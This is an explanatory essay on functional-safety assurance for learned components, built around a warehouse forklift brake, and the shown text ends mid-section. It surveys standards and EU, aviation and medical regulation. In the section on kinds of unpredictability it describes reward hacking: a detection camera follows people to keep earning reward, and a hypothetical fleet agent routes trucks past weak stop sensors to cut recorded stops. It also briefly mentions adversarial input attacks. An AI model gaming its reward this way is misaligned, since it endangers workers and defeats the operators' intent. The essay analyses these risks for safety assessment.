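# Should safety assurance demand more of systems whose behaviour is learned and hard to predict?

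## What is assurance, and why is it harder for learned behaviour?

Safety assurance is the engineering work of showing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, before people rely on it and for as long as they do. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard wording for assurance, "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. Aircraft makers, railways, chemical plants and car companies all do this work, but none does the same amount for every part. A motor that reclines a seat gets a light check, while a brake controller gets years of documents, tests and outside review. The assurance burden is the amount and strictness of this work, and engineers have long set it mainly by how much harm a failure could do.

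Learned components get their behaviour from fitting a model to data rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. The difficulty of predicting that behaviour is a second possible basis for demanding more assurance. Whether it should count in its own right depends partly on how the harm-based method works and why it suits learned components so badly.

### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

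A warehouse forklift with an emergency brake carries pallets down aisles where people on foot also pick goods. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, provides the vocabulary for discussing its safety, most of it borrowed from IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. Harm is injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a moving truck that weighs a few tonnes. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A safety function is intended to bring equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, for one specific hazardous event. For the forklift, the event is a person stepping into the truck's path, and the function is to stop the truck in time.

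Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly. IEC 61508 ranks it below inherently safe design (such as walkways that never cross the truck lanes) and above information for users (such as signs and training).

Engineers grade safety functions by integrity level, which depends on the situation in which the function has to work. In the car industry's scheme, as described by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, the level is called ASIL and depends on three judgements: how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how well someone could still control it. ASIL D is the strictest grade and ASIL A the least strict. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. An assessor working from the machinery standards makes much the same judgements about a forklift. Being hit can kill. Pickers share the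 aisles all shift, so exposure is high. A picker with their back turned has perhaps a second to get clear. The brake therefore needs a level near the top of the scale. If the owner fences the aisles and lets people in only when the trucks are parked, exposure falls and so does the level, even though the brake is unchanged.

A high level requires different things in practice for different kinds of failure. A random failure comes from wear or breakage, as when a relay welds shut. ISO/IEC define a systematic failure as one related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. Engineers worried mostly about random failures when they built safety functions purely in hardware, but software shifted their concern to systematic ones.

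According to Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools for avionics software, engineers who know the failure rates of mechanical and electronic parts can calculate the failure probability of the whole system, but there is no agreed way to calculate a rate for design errors. Relays fail randomly, wearing out at different times, so counting failures among a thousand of them gives a rate. But every copy of a program contains the same fault and fails on the same input, so how often the copies fail in service depends on how often that input occurs, which nobody can determine from the code.

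So for software, the integrity level sets how strictly people must work. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, told commenters on a proposed rule that for development errors it translates a safety objective such as "Extremely Improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) describes the industrial grade, the SIL, similarly, as confidence that a safety function will be effective. That confidence rests on engineering judgement about which methods to apply at each level of risk. A higher grade typically means more detailed requirements, a trace from each requirement to the code that implements it, more thorough tests and more independent reviewers.

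Predictability already has a partly implicit role in safety assurance. The Institution of Engineering and Technology calls a technology ideal for safety if it is fully predictable under all conditions and fails safe. It concedes that absolute adherence to this ideal would make air travel impossible, and adds that conventional standards limit complexity to preserve predictability. Engineers have treated predictability as a result of good process, but have generally not treated its absence as a separate reason to demand more assurance.

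### Four versions of one brake

Suppose the truck travels at 3 metres per second, the electronics need 0.3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the truck by 2 metres per second every second. The truck covers 0.9 metres before braking begins and $3^2/(2\times 2) = 2.25$ metres while braking, so the function has to trigger when the person is at least 3.15 metres away. Four designs could trigger it in time.

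- **Version A** has a laser scanner that measures distances in a flat fan ahead of the truck, and a rule that an engineer wrote: if anything stands within 3.5 metres, stop.
- **Version B** has a camera and a neural network. Engineers trained the network on labelled images to pick out people, then froze it, so that none of its parameters change after release.
- **Version C** has the same camera and network, but the network goes on adjusting its parameters from what the camera records in use.
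- **Version D** has a general-purpose AI agent, built on a large language model, that plans routes, sets speeds and issues stop commands for the whole fleet.

The scanner cannot distinguish a picker from a pallet, so version A stops for both. A busy warehouse loses time to stops that protect nobody, which is a good reason to want version B.

All four brakes operate in the same aisle, around the same pickers, so severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm are similar (somewhat worse for version D, where one bad decision can affect every truck at once). A method that looks only at harm therefore gives them roughly the same level, although few assessors would be equally confident in all four.

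When the network in version B fails to mark a person, nothing has broken. The same parameters applied to the same image give the same miss on every truck in the fleet, so the failure is by definition systematic. A failure rate therefore cannot be derived from the design of a learned component, and confidence has to come from a strict development process. But that process consists largely of writing requirements, tracing them into the code and covering the code with tests, and these steps apply to very little of a trained network. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) states that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings are hard to analyse, and that the statistical techniques that might replace them remain controversial for safety software.

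### The five verification problems in TR 5469

Clause 9.2 of TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists five problems in verifying a component made from data. The clause has no legal force. Ladkin points out that a technical report contains guidance and no requirements, though courts and other outside bodies read such documents as showing how the profession thinks things should be. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor that contains requirements, is in preparation, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute, DIN.

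The first problem is the lack of a prior specification, which partly causes the others. In training, the choice of data and the loss function (the formula that scores the network's errors) take the place of a written description of what the component should do. Version A has a sentence that an assessor can check, whereas Version B has, say, 200,000 images in which someone drew boxes around people. If the truck then fails to stop for a picker crouching behind a carton, the engineers haven't broken a requirement about crouching, because they never wrote one. In *EUROCAE WG114*, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), three leading members of the aviation industry's working group on the subject, chose pedestrian detection as their example of a problem that is difficult to specify. Vagueness also affects the grading of risk. According to clause 8.4.1 of TR 5469, a vague specification can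 undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because what counts as the safety function depends on the specification.

Learned behaviour also cannot be separated into parts. In conventional work, an engineer designs a measure against each risk in the hazard analysis and tries to keep the measures from interfering, so that each can be tested separately. With version A, widening the stop zone on the left changes one number and leaves the right side alone. With version B, suppose the trucks brake late for people in dark clothing in dim aisles. The engineers add ten thousand images of dark clothing and retrain the network, which changes all its parameters. It probably gets better at detecting people in dark clothing, but the engineers need new tests to know whether it still marks people on ladders as reliably as before.

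Limited test coverage is the third problem. Testers of ordinary software use the structure of the problem description and the structure of the program. Because the two roughly correspond, a modest set of tests can exercise both. The program in version A has a branch for "something in the zone" and a branch for "nothing in the zone", and a tester visits each. A neural network has no such branches. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% structural coverage. One photograph of an empty aisle would reach full coverage without testing how the network responds to people.

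The fourth is the "non-predictable nature" of AI systems, as the drafters call it. They write that the outputs only seem probabilistic, "although the algorithm itself is deterministic". Version B gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, but a moving truck almost never delivers the same image twice, because the light shifts, a box has moved or the picker's arm is at another angle. To someone on the warehouse floor, the brake therefore seems to work with some probability. The drafters note that this also weakens conventional test methods, especially those that examine the inside of the program.

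The last difficulty is drift, where the network stays the same while the warehouse changes. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, for example when the owner replaces the old lamps, workers start wearing winter jackets, or a technician fits a new camera with slightly different colours. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. An example in TR 5469 closely resembles the forklift. A model uses sensor readings to judge the smallest acceptable distance to a worker, then someone raises the machine's speed without including that change in the model's inputs. The same readings still produce the old distance, which is no longer safe. Retraining can repair drift, but every update then needs a new round of assessment.

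Aviation engineers had reached a similar diagnosis three years earlier. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European body that write aerospace standards, founded a joint committee in 2019 that soon included more than 500 people, regulators among them. Its first product was the "Statement of Concerns", published as AIR6988 in the United States and ER-022 in Europe. According to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the committee assessed whether the current standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems were compatible with a typical machine-learning project. EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021) calls the result a gap analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". The committee's later summary slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), list three parts of the gap: engineering starts from data instead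 of requirements and models, humans cannot directly understand the design of the resulting model, and nobody can trace the machine-produced low-level design back to what the function is for.

Accounts of the committee's verdict differ in strength. Warwick reported for Aviation Week, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, that existing standards are not adequate. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe the traditional methods as not sufficient on their own, which implies keeping them and adding others. Neither the committee's statement nor TR 5469 rests on an experiment. Both record the agreed judgement of specialists, many of whose employers would like to certify learned components, so they had little motive to exaggerate the gap. Filling it has taken longer than they hoped. In February 2021, Gabreau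 and colleagues showed a roadmap with a first standard in 2022, but EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, lists that standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Nolte and colleagues think that engineers blame too much of this on AI. In their view, much of the difficulty with automated vehicles comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, even for a car running on hand-written rules. They attribute a narrower set of difficulties to AI: the opacity of the model, large changes in output after slight changes in input, and the question of whether a data set is sufficient. This distinction seems right. Of the five problems, drift and some of the missing specification would affect any brake that has to recognise people, while non-separability and the collapse of structural coverage arise from the use of a network.

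### Kinds of unpredictability

Here, a system is unpredictable to the extent that a competent assessor cannot say beforehand what it will do. People use the word for at least six different things, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The simplest kind of unpredictability is random variation between runs, where the same input gives different outputs because the system makes some choices at random. Language models usually work this way. They pick each word at random, with some words more likely than others, so version D could send a truck down aisle 4 on Monday and aisle 6 on Tuesday from identical orders. This kind is also the easiest to study, because an assessor can repeat the run and count how often each output occurs.

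Even a network with no randomness can be sensitive to small changes in its input. In an adversarial attack, someone computes a tiny alteration to an image, usually invisible to a person, that completely changes the network's output. Researchers have done this with printed stickers on real objects. A warehouse has few attackers, but TR 5469 warns that hardware faults or ordinary noise in the input may also change the output noticeably. A fatal road accident gives an example of unstable output. In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Ladkin, the system had sensed her, but its classification of the obstacle kept changing and resetting during the last five seconds, and the vehicle braked only a fraction of a second before it hit her. Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency brake in favour of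 its own system.

Learned systems can fail on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, because "what is not in the data cannot be learned" (clause 9.1). If no training image contains a person lying on the floor, nobody can predict version B's output for such a person. The output may well be correct, but the assessor has no grounds for saying so.

Version C is the one that changes after deployment. An assessor can test the network on the day of release, but by spring the trucks run on different parameters. ISO/IEC warn that continued learning undermines verification, because the behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. But sometimes a system is meant to adapt. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 with an adaptive neural network in its controls, so that the pilot could keep flying normally after losing some of the control surfaces. Ladkin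 notes that NASA did this with a human pilot aboard and over a nearly empty stretch of the Mojave desert.

Opacity to the assessor is different because it concerns the means of forecasting behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. With ordinary software, an engineer can step through the code and see why it produced an output. In a neural network, the engineer finds numbers that correspond to no human reason. Opacity also depends on who is looking and with what tools, so it can decrease without any change to the network.

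The last kind is abilities or aims that the developer did not foresee. TR 5469 gives a small example, which it calls reward hacking, in which a camera system rewarded for detecting people learns to follow them around to keep earning reward, leaving other areas unwatched. Version D has much more scope for this. Suppose its operators reward the agent for fewer emergency stops. It could slow the trucks near people, as they intended, but it could also route trucks past places where the stop sensors work badly, a plan nobody would have written or thought to test for.

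The four brakes differ a good deal across these kinds. The table gives a rough judgement, not a measurement.

| Kind of unpredictability | A: scanner and rules | B: frozen network | C: network still learning | D: AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | None | None, if the hardware computes in a fixed order | None between updates | Usual |
| Small input changes | Only at the edge of the stop zone | Yes | Yes | Yes, including changes of wording |
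| Out-of-distribution inputs | Few, such as glass or a load hanging above the beam | Yes | Yes, though learning may narrow the gap | Yes, over a far wider range |
| Change after deployment | None | None in the network, but the warehouse changes | Yes, by design | Yes, if the supplier updates the model |
| Opacity | Low | High | High, and new after each update | High |
| Unforeseen abilities or aims | None | Unlikely | Possible, depending on what the updates reward | Yes |

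### Deterministic and still hard to predict

Specialists disagree, at least in their wording, about whether learned components are predictable. EUROCAE's committee page attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs of machine learning are "neither random nor unpredictable", because they follow the statistics of the training data. TR 5469 takes a middle position, describing deterministic models whose outputs seem probabilistic. Distinguishing determinism from predictability resolves most of the disagreement.

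The frozen network computes $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the image, $\theta$ the fixed parameters and $y$ the output. It is deterministic because the same $x$ always gives the same $y$. Whether it is predictable also depends on the assessor, who needs a shorter description $g$, such as a rule or a mental picture, that agrees with $f_\theta$ on the inputs the truck will meet. For version A, one sentence about 3.5 metres agrees with the system's behaviour nearly everywhere, but no such sentence exists for version B. The assessor can run version B on any available image and get a repeatable answer, but cannot test every possible image, because even a greyscale camera with 640 by 480 pixels and 256 shades can produce $256^{307{,}200}$ of them, or about $10^{739{,}811}$.

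That number matters less than it seems to, because a laser scanner also has far too many possible readings to list, yet the one sentence covers them all. The problem with version B is that it has no such sentence. The assessor has to assume that the system treats untested images like the tested ones around them, and sensitivity to small changes is direct evidence against that assumption.

Bezzecchi and colleagues are right about averages. If the warehouse resembles the training data, an assessor may be able to forecast that version B will mark, say, 997 people out of 1,000. The assessor still can't predict which three it will miss, and for a brake that matters a lot. If the three are scattered at random, the model will probably correct each miss in the next video frame. If all three are people kneeling at the bottom shelf, the next frame shows the same kneeling person, and the model repeatedly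 misses whoever restocks that shelf. The SAE International and EUROCAE slides treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. That is a reasonable way to run a certification office. But without a full specification, "correct" can only mean that the model met a performance threshold on some body of data, and the slides themselves equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds.

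Hand-written software can be unpredictable too. The Institution of Engineering and Technology gives the example of the simple requirement that a vehicle shall not pass a red light, which is wrong when the signal has failed or a police officer waves the driver on. Unless the developers thought of every case, even a conventional system may behave unexpectedly. Larger systems are harder to predict. If version A grew for ten years, with exceptions for loading docks, ramps, wet floors and three models of truck, it might hold four hundred rules spread over several controllers. An engineer could read any one rule but would find it much harder to predict how they all behave together. The institution warns in its guidance that such interactions can lead to accident sequences that the formal analysis never identified. Cryptographic hash functions are an extreme case. They are short, hand-written and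 completely deterministic, but they are designed so that nobody can foresee the output without running them.

The large rule-based program still has one advantage after a surprise, because an engineer can trace the bad stop to rule 212, find the requirement behind it and fix both. With the network, the engineer can trace the stop only as far as the parameters, and it may be hard even to tell whether the data was missing a use case.

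Some learned components are entirely predictable. Engineers might fit a formula for the truck's stopping distance, $d = av + bv^2$, to a few hundred test runs, where $v$ is the speed. The component is learned because the values of $a$ and $b$ come from data. An assessor can plot the curve, compare it with the physics and find nothing odd at any speed. Under TR 5469, the existing functional-safety standards apply unchanged where people can analyse and verify the parameters that training produced.

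## Which safety rules already ask more of learned components?

### Precedents from before machine learning

Engineers were basing assurance requirements on factors other than potential harm long before anyone tried to certify a neural network. In 2000 the aviation standards body RTCA published DO-254, its guidance on airborne electronic hardware. It classes a hardware item as simple if a comprehensive set of deterministic tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly in all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour, and as complex otherwise.

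Under DO-254, an item's design assurance level depends on the harm it could cause, as usual, but the work required at that level depends on how testable the item is. A circuit that releases a brake when three switches close, and that has no memory of earlier states, has eight input combinations, so a technician can try them all in a few minutes. Its makers must still verify it and track its versions, but they don't need extensive documents about how they designed it. A complex item at the same level needs written requirements, records of each design stage, and test results that trace back to the requirements.

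This is close to demanding more of systems because they are unpredictable, since it depends on whether an assessor can establish the behaviour in advance, regardless of whether that behaviour was learned or designed. A frozen pedestrian detector counts as complex because nobody can test it on every possible image, but so does a hand-designed chip with a few hundred bits of memory. The heavier process works for the chip, but it starts from a list of requirements, which nobody has for the detector.

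The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), normally grades a hazard by severity and probability. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, on the grounds that the probability of a software failure can't be estimated from historical data. The strictest of its five categories covers software that acts on dangerous hardware on its own, with no chance for a person or another device to step in. Lower categories cover software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, and software that only informs an operator's decisions.

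A matrix then combines the category with severity. If the worst outcome is a death, developers of fully autonomous software must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If the software only informs an operator, developers can skip analysing the design and code. All four forklift brakes fall in the strictest cell, because a picker has about a second to react and nothing else will stop the truck. So the matrix sets the same requirements for a laser scanner as for a language-model agent. A designer can reduce the required work by giving the software less authority, without learning anything new about how it behaves. Later schemes reuse this idea.

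### The AI entry in IEC 61508-3

Engineers often cite IEC 61508 as advising against AI from SIL 2 upward. The entry they mean, in the software part of the 2010 edition, is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which has no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. It is listed among software architecture techniques, next to other ways of handling faults, such as retrying a failed operation. In the accompanying description, an AI system forecasts faults and corrects them during operation, using rules that people can derive from the specification and check against it. That sounds more like a 1990s expert system correcting faults in a controller than a network that detects people in camera images.

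The entry therefore covers less than its reputation suggests. It also isn't a ban, since developers can still use a technique that the standard does not recommend if they justify the choice and agree it with their assessor. The next entry, "dynamic reconfiguration", has the same grades and covers software that rearranges itself around failed hardware. Both techniques change what a safety system does while it is running, so I think the drafters were probably more worried about change in use than about learning.

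ISO/IEC TR 5469 evidently does not treat the entry as settling the matter, because it has an annex on applying IEC 61508-3 to AI technology. It does note that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it.

### Technology class and usage level in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies components on two axes. One is technology class, which depends on whether existing functional-safety standards can handle the component. Developers can build and review a class I component entirely under those standards. For class II, the standards are not sufficient, but developers can find additional methods to cover the rest. For class III, they know of no adequate set of methods.

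The usage level depends on the component's influence on the safety function, and there are six:

- **A1:** the AI is part of the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically.
- **A2:** the AI is part of that system but cannot make such decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
- **B1 and B2:** engineers use the AI only as a development tool, again with and without automatic decisions in the resulting function.
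- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designers have separated the two well enough.

The forklift brakes fit into this grid roughly as follows. The placements are a matter of judgement, because the scheme has no test for deciding them.

| Design | Usage level | Technology class | What follows |
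|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: scanner and rules | Outside the grid (no AI) | None | Ordinary functional-safety standards |
| Stopping-distance formula fitted to test runs | A1 | I | The same standards |
| Version B: frozen network | A1 | II if developers can justify a set of methods, otherwise III | Additional properties and methods, chosen for the case |
| Version C: network still learning | A1 | III for now | No adequate set of methods |
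| Version D: AI agent | A1 | III | No adequate set of methods |
| Scanner as the brake, with a camera network that only slows trucks earlier | D, if the camera can't delay or weaken the scanner's stop | Any | Existing standards for the scanner, nothing special for the network |

For class II, the extra work is to choose the properties the component needs, such as robustness to noise, and then find methods and acceptance criteria for each. Developers do this separately for data gathering, training and operation. ISO/IEC leave the choice of properties to the individual case, so two competent teams could end up with quite different amounts of extra work for the same network.

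The class also depends on the state of the art. If researchers found a convincing way to verify pedestrian detectors, version B would move from class III to class II even though its parameters hadn't changed. The technology class therefore measures what assessors can currently show about a component, which is close to the meaning of unpredictability used here. Learning affects the class only indirectly, since the fitted formula is learned and is still in class I.

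The last row of the table shows how much a designer can gain by separation. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an example, a system designed for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. If the gas leaks, one model estimates the leak rate and another forecasts how the cloud will spread, so that operators can act early. A conventional controller, independent of both models, shuts everything down when the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit. The designers therefore claim level D, and note that this level even permits models that update themselves in use.

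The claim holds for the shutdown, which works whatever the models predict, but it is weaker for the operators. The forecast is meant to change what they do before the shutdown triggers, so a falsely reassuring one could lead them to wait, and the shutdown would then have to work more often. An assessor could reasonably argue for level C. The warehouse owner has a different problem. If the scanner still controls the braking, it will keep causing the needless stops for pallets that the owner wanted a camera to prevent.

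TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, does not seem to have been published yet. Flehmig and colleagues list it as a committee draft and say that no standard on the subject exists.

### "Self-evolving" safety components in machinery law

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, includes machine learning among its criteria for requiring independent assessment. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers forklifts. Makers of most machines assess their own products and sign a declaration, but makers of products in the six categories in Part A of Annex I must use a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state.

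Four of the six are familiar workshop hazards, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated nail guns. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. For this machinery, the notified body assesses only the learned system, not the whole machine.

*Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA, describes the three routes open to a manufacturer. The notified body can examine a specimen of the product, after which the manufacturer ensures that production matches it. It can instead approve the manufacturer's full quality system, or examine each unit individually. None of these routes prescribes a particular technical test for a neural network, and the extra burden is mainly outside review of the evidence.

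Under Article 6, the European Commission first judges a product's risk in the usual way, from the probability and severity of harm. A product with a serious potential risk then goes into Part A if at least one of four further conditions holds. One is a lack of harmonised standards, the European standards that makers can follow to be presumed compliant. Another is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new technologies. If none of the four holds, the product goes into the milder Part B. Uncertainty about how to assess a risk can therefore raise the burden, but only for products whose potential risk is already serious. The burden could later fall, because the Commission can move a category to Part B as standards and methods mature.

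The legislators gave somewhat different reasons for the listing. These appear in the agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Recital 54, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, cites the opacity of such systems, their autonomy, their connections to other devices and their dependence on data. The legislators thought these traits could make harm much more likely and more serious, so opacity counts here only because it may lead to more harm.

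Annex III adds design duties for machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying autonomy. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. For version C, the maker must work out in advance what the network might learn from a winter when the aisles are dark and people wear bulky jackets.

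### Does the law cover frozen networks?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Version C clearly qualifies. Version B evolved only during training, and specialists disagree about whether that counts.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, interprets the law as covering capabilities that come from machine learning, whenever the learning took place, including those of networks that their makers froze before release. It argues that the unpredictability regulators want to control exists in frozen models too. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) concludes instead that fully trained systems fall outside these provisions from the start. Gorenflos López treats the question as open, with many gradations between the two extremes.

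The legislators came closest to an answer in Recital 55, but it doesn't resolve the matter. It excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first half of that description because it can no longer learn, but it fits the second half badly because nobody programmed it in the usual sense. If software must meet both halves to be excluded, version B may still be covered.

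The wording elsewhere supports the narrow reading. Annex III refers to a "learning phase" of the machine and to evolution over its life, which both suggest change after sale. And if every trained model were self-evolving, the words "using machine learning approaches" would add very little. But the reasons in recital 54 support the broad reading, because a frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that keeps learning.

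Both organisations have an interest in how the rule is read. Intertek sells assessments and would gain from a wide duty. TÜV AI.Lab belongs to five certification companies that would also gain from one, which makes its narrow reading more notable. But it was arguing that machinery law is too limited to replace the EU's AI Act, and a gap in that law's coverage of frozen models helped its argument. On the text alone, the narrow reading seems somewhat more likely. It also produces an odd result, which can be seen in the ways a company could sell version B.

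If a camera maker sells the detector as a separate safety component, the detector falls under Part B even on the narrow reading, as version A's scanner does, because it is a protective device that detects people. The maker may then certify it without a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), participants worried that existing standards cover the AI requirements only partly. Until better standards exist, the camera maker will probably need a notified body on either reading.

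If the truck maker trains the same network and builds it into its own forklift, then on the narrow reading it can assess the network without an outside body, because ordinary forklifts are in neither part of the list. The same network would get more scrutiny if it were sold separately.

The Commission is preparing a guide that may settle this. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four chapters by 11 November 2026, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions. The Commission has confirmed to the expert group that the guide will not be binding. Since the law is about to apply, a cautious maker of version B would do well to involve a notified body anyway.

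### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, can cover frozen models because its definition of an AI system says a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't require it to. Until this summer, machinery was in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so makers of high-risk AI for machines would have had to follow both the Act and EU machinery law directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to Section B, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to machines.

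In exchange, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It must do this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given to it by the legislators, and the requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

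In March, TÜV AI.Lab warned of a regulatory vacuum lasting five to ten years if all twelve groups of product laws were moved out of Section A, as the European Parliament had proposed. By its count, eleven of the twelve contain no AI-specific requirements. The final law moved only machinery and set a binding date, so the gap should be much shorter. It may last about eighteen months, from January 2027 until the delegated acts apply. During that time, machine makers will have only the provisions on self-evolving behaviour and the general safety requirements to follow.

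The legislators name "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks inherent to AI that the Act's requirements address, but unpredictability doesn't decide which systems have to meet those requirements. The delegated acts will cover AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Whether a safety component is high-risk depends on whether the product has to undergo third-party assessment, which depends on the Machinery Regulation's lists. If the narrow reading of "self-evolving" is right, the frozen network inside the truck could avoid assessment by a notified body in 2027 and the new AI requirements in 2028. The detector sold separately is more likely to have to meet the AI requirements, because the 2026 law implies that AI can be high-risk even where the maker may use harmonised standards instead of an outside assessor.

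### Aviation's levels and limits

EASA combines more triggers than the schemes above. Its 2021 and 2024 concept papers apply to machine learning as such, including frozen models. They sort systems into three AI levels. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it works in a team with a person, and at level 3 it acts largely on its own. The objectives an applicant must meet depend on the AI level and on the assurance level, which is based on how severe a failure would be. They include learning assurance, a process that covers the data and the training.

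EASA also set initial limits that applicants could not overcome with more evidence. It expected to restrict applications in which a learned part would need design assurance level A or B, the two highest, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. Applicants could not avoid this restriction by using redundancy to lower the learned part's level. EASA said it would revisit the limit as experience grew. It also left systems that keep learning in operation out of scope.

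If EASA regulated forklifts, version C would be ineligible because it keeps learning. Version B would be eligible in principle, but controlling a brake whose failure can kill would probably exceed the cap on criticality. The same network could still be used to warn a driver, because a miss would matter less. DO-254 lets makers compensate for an item's complexity with more process, whereas the cap reflects doubt that enough process exists yet.

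In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn this guidance into detailed specifications for levels 1 and 2, and took comments until February 2026. A further proposal would connect the specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In July 2026 the European Union amended its basic aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The legislators described such requirements in sector laws as still to come. For now, EASA's proportionality scheme is mostly a guide to what applicants can expect.

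### Changes approved in advance for medical devices

A company that significantly changes an approved medical device normally has to submit it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, US law has allowed companies to include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks companies to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can, for example, retrain a stroke-detection model on images from a new scanner without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

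The law covers all kinds of devices, but it matters most for learned ones. The British medicines regulator discussed such plans at a workshop, and MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* says AI devices are likely to need relatively frequent updates after sale. A plan requires the company to say before approval how the device may change. The Machinery Regulation works similarly. It requires a new assessment for a "substantial modification", which by definition the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so the original risk assessment has to cover version C's planned learning.

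### What each scheme responds to

Most of the newer schemes either impose extra duties on Version C or exclude it outright. How Version B is treated depends much more on which scheme applies and how an assessor interprets that scheme.

| Scheme | Learning itself | Change in use | Authority | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-254 | No, though a network would count as complex | No | No | Yes, through the design assurance level |
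| MIL-STD-882E | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| IEC 61508-3, entry on AI | Only for AI that corrects faults | Probably the underlying concern | No | Yes, from SIL 2 |
| TR 5469 | Indirectly, where existing standards don't fit | Yes, because it weakens verification | Yes, through the usage level | Outside the grid, through the integrity level |
| Machinery Regulation | Disputed for frozen models | Yes | Partly: the system must ensure a safety function | Yes, as a condition for listing |
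| AI requirements for machinery, due by August 2028 | Yes, for systems that count as high-risk | Yes, through monitoring after sale | Partly, as above | Yes, through the high-risk classification |
| EASA's concept papers | Yes | Out of scope | Yes, through the AI level | Yes, with an initial cap |
| FDA change control plans | No | Yes | No | Yes, through the ordinary device rules |

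## How is a safety argument made for a component without a full specification?

For ordinary safety software, the argument follows a chain from hazard to test. In version A of the forklift brake, the hazard is a truck hitting a picker, so the engineers write a requirement to stop whenever anything stands within 3.5 metres. A programmer implements it as one comparison, and a tester puts a box at 3.4 metres and then at 3.6. An auditor can trace every requirement to code and a test, and every line of code back to a requirement, so the program does nothing beyond its requirements.

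Version B keeps much of this chain, including the hazard and a requirement to stop for people. The program that runs the network is ordinary software that multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, so engineers can trace and test it as usual. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft aviation standard leaves the existing software and hardware standards unchanged for this part. But engineers cannot trace the network's individual parameters to requirements. They cannot cite a requirement for setting one parameter to 0.31 rather than 0.29, and an auditor who removed it could not say which requirement the network would then fail.

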